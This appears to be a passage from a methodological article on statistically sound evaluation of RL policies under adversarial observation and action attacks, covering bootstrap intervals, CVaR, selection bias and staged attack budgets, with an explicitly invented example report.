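Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that most published comparisons of reinforcement-learning methods gave a single average with no measure of its uncertainty. In *RLiable*, a summary of that work, Agarwal and Castro (2021) warn that such practices can make progress seem faster than it is while slowing it down.

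The paper recommends bootstrap intervals. For a sweep on one task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the mean attacked return of each of the $N$ trained policies at one epsilon.
2. Draw $N$ of these values at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and average them.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

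With several tasks, the tester draws the policies separately within each task, which statisticians call stratified sampling.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are very few policies. With three, every bootstrap average lies between the lowest and highest values, so the interval misses the true mean whenever all three values fall on the same side of it. If the distribution of returns is symmetric, this happens 25% of the time, and a "95%" interval from three policies on one task contains the true mean only 75% of the time. With five policies it contains the true mean at most 94% of the time, and with ten this limit no longer matters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data than intervals based on Student's t-distribution, which are a good alternative if the returns fit their assumptions.

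A sweep also involves many comparisons. A tester might compare two equally robust methods at ten perturbation sizes, with a 5% risk of error each time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 40%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, so the tester would use 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. Shared episodes make the comparisons less independent, so this correction is stricter than necessary.

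### Look at the worst episodes as well

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for summarising runs across tasks. It resists outliers, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) notes, and it uses more of the data than the median does, so it needs fewer runs for the same precision.

The interquartile mean works well for comparing ordinary performance, but it discards the worst quarter of attacked episodes. Suppose a robot scores 4,000 in 80% of episodes and falls in the other 20%, scoring 400. The interquartile mean is 4,000, as if the attack had no effect, while the ordinary mean is 3,280.

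Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst results. At a level of 10%, it covers the worst tenth of episodes, which have a mean result of 400 here. A test of 200 episodes leaves only 20 for this estimate, so CVaR needs a longer test than the mean does. An attacker trained to minimise the mean also may not do the most harm to the worst tenth.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* applies CVaR to attackers instead of episodes, by averaging the policy's returns against the strongest few per cent of attackers. In one comparison of five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers, an agent that some attackers could reduce to a catastrophic return ranked above an agent with no such failures by both mean and median. The ranking can also depend on the percentage of attackers included in the CVaR average. On Walker2d, the Advis policy beat the one with the smoothness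 penalty at percentages up to 2%, but lost to it between 2% and 10%.

CVaR over attackers depends on which attackers the tester includes. Suppose 10 of 100 attackers reduce the return to 1,000 and the rest leave it at 3,000. The CVaR at 10% is 1,000. If the tester adds another 100 attackers that all leave the return at 3,000, the worst 10% contains ten strong attackers and ten weak ones, and the CVaR rises to 2,000, even though the policy hasn't changed and the lowest return is still 1,000. The lowest return is therefore the better measure for estimating the worst-case curve, with CVaR over episodes reported beside it to show how bad the failures are.

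### Retest the worst attacker on new episodes

Choosing the lowest of many measured returns biases the estimate downward. Suppose 100 attackers are equally strong and each reduces the robot's true mean return to 2,000. If the tester runs each attacker for 100 episodes and episode returns have a standard deviation of 1,500, each measured mean has a standard error of 150. By chance, the lowest of the 100 means will on average be 2.5 standard errors too low, at about 1,620.

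The bias grows slowly with the number of attackers. If they are equally strong, the lowest mean is about 1.5 standard errors too low with ten attackers and about 3.5 with 2,328, the number that Andam and colleagues ran. Their Walker2d policy with the smoothness penalty had a lowest return of 401, with a standard deviation of 2,097. With that standard deviation, a mean over 1,000 episodes would have a standard error of 66 and a bias of up to about 230. This estimate is rough because the 401 is an interquartile mean and the attackers weren't equally strong, which reduces the bias.

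Choosing the attacker on one set of episodes and measuring the return it causes on a fresh set removes the selection bias. The second measurement estimates what that attacker achieves, so it is again an upper estimate of the worst-case return. Using the same starting positions for all attackers during the search also helps, because an easy or difficult set then affects all of them rather than favoring one.

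Choosing among policies causes the opposite error. If a tester trains ten equally good policies and reports the one with the highest return under attack, that return will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The chosen policy therefore also needs testing on fresh episodes, preferably against newly trained attackers, since its high return may be due to poorly trained original attackers.

### Spend most of the computation where it matters

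At the scale of the evaluation by Andam and colleagues, testing all 24 policies at six perturbation sizes would take about 199,000 CPU-hours, or more than eight days on 1,000 processor cores.

A staged design runs attacks that need little compute at every perturbation size and more demanding attacks at only a few. Of the three attacks, Robust Sarsa needs the least compute. Running it at six sizes and SA-RL and PA-AD at only two would take 3,452 CPU-hours per policy instead of 8,292. All 24 policies would take about 83,000 CPU-hours under this design.

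Their results show what might be missed at the perturbation sizes where only Robust Sarsa was run. For three of the 24 policies, another attack lowered the return by over 900 points more than Robust Sarsa did. Leaving out the other attacks could also change the ranking. RaC-SA, one of the methods tested on Walker2d, adjusts the weight of the smoothness penalty automatically during training. Its policy ranked first of eight under Robust Sarsa, with a return of 4,858, but fourth when all three attacks counted, because SA-RL reduced its return to 3,866. The earlier screening with Robust Sarsa also favoured policies that resist that attack.

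The curve from a low-compute attack can also lead the tester to choose the wrong sizes for the high-compute attacks. If the return under Robust Sarsa stays flat up to 0.10, a tester might run the high-compute attacks only at 0.10 and above, and never discover that one of them makes the robot fall at 0.04. It makes sense to run at least one high-compute attack at a size on the apparent plateau. A low return there is an upper limit on the worst-case return at every larger size, whereas a low return at 0.16 doesn't limit the worst-case return at 0.04. The training epsilon is another good choice, because a policy may have learned to resist the low-compute attack in particular at that size.

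### A completed report

The two tables below report the invented study. The first describes the set-up and gives the costs, calculated at the rate per attacker that Andam and colleagues reported.

| Item | Observation attacks | Action attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Minimise the undiscounted return | Minimise the undiscounted return |
| Target | All 17 readings, before clipping | All 6 torques, clipped to the motors' limits |
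| Norm and units | $\ell_\infty$, in standard deviations from one baseline policy | $\ell_\infty$, as a fraction of maximum torque |
| Exposure | Every step, with a new budget each time | Every step, with a new budget each time |
| Knowledge | Policy weights, defence code, true state | Policy weights, defence code, true state |
| Training epsilon | 0.05 | None |
| Policies | 10 training seeds of one method | The same 10 |
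| Attacks at every size | Random noise, Robust Sarsa (56 attackers) | Random noise, critic-based attack (56 attackers) |
| Attacks at selected sizes | SA-RL (60 attackers) at 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.64 | Trained attacker (60 attackers) at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.80 |
| Episodes per policy | 100 to choose the attacker, 200 new ones to report | 100 to choose the attacker, 200 new ones to report |
| Attack size that halves the return | 0.08 | 0.25 |
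| Noise size that halves the return | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Estimated floor | 290 | 150 |
| Computation | 3,300 CPU-hours | 2,600 CPU-hours |

The second table gives the returns under observation attacks. The intervals are 95% bootstrap intervals over the ten policies, and the last column gives the mean return over the worst tenth of episodes under the attack with the lowest mean return.

| Epsilon | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | Lowest mean | Interval | Worst 10% |
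|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | – | – | 4,000 | 3,900–4,090 | 3,850 |
| 0.02 | 3,990 | 3,900 | – | 3,900 | 3,760–4,020 | 2,950 |
| 0.04 | 3,980 | 3,660 | 3,550 | 3,550 | 3,310–3,760 | 400 |
| 0.05 (training) | 3,970 | 3,450 | 3,280 | 3,280 | 2,980–3,550 | 400 |
| 0.06 | 3,960 | 2,950 | – | 2,950 | 2,600–3,280 | 390 |
| 0.07 | 3,950 | 2,450 | – | 2,450 | 2,090–2,810 | 390 |
| 0.08 | 3,930 | 2,150 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,540–2,270 | 380 |
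| 0.16 | 3,700 | 1,150 | – | 1,150 | 880–1,430 | 350 |
| 0.32 | 2,500 | 480 | – | 480 | 390–580 | 260 |
| 0.40 | 1,950 | 400 | – | 400 | 330–480 | 240 |
| 0.64 | 900 | 310 | 330 | 310 | 270–350 | 210 |

The mean falls below 2,000 at 0.08, but the interval there includes 2,000, so sampling error could move the critical epsilon to a larger size. The staged design could move it to a smaller one. SA-RL reduced the return by 170 points more than Robust Sarsa at 0.05 and by 250 more at 0.08, but the sweep didn't include it at 0.07, where a similar advantage would reduce the return to about 2,200. The last column shows that the damage starts at a much smaller epsilon. At 0.04 the policies keep 89% of their clean return on average, but the robot already falls in the worst tenth of episodes.

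The library that accompanies *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* saves each episode's return, the random seeds, the attack settings and the statistics used to normalise the observations. With those files, a reader can recalculate the critical epsilon and its interval for a different threshold, such as 3,000 instead of 2,000, without rerunning the attacks.
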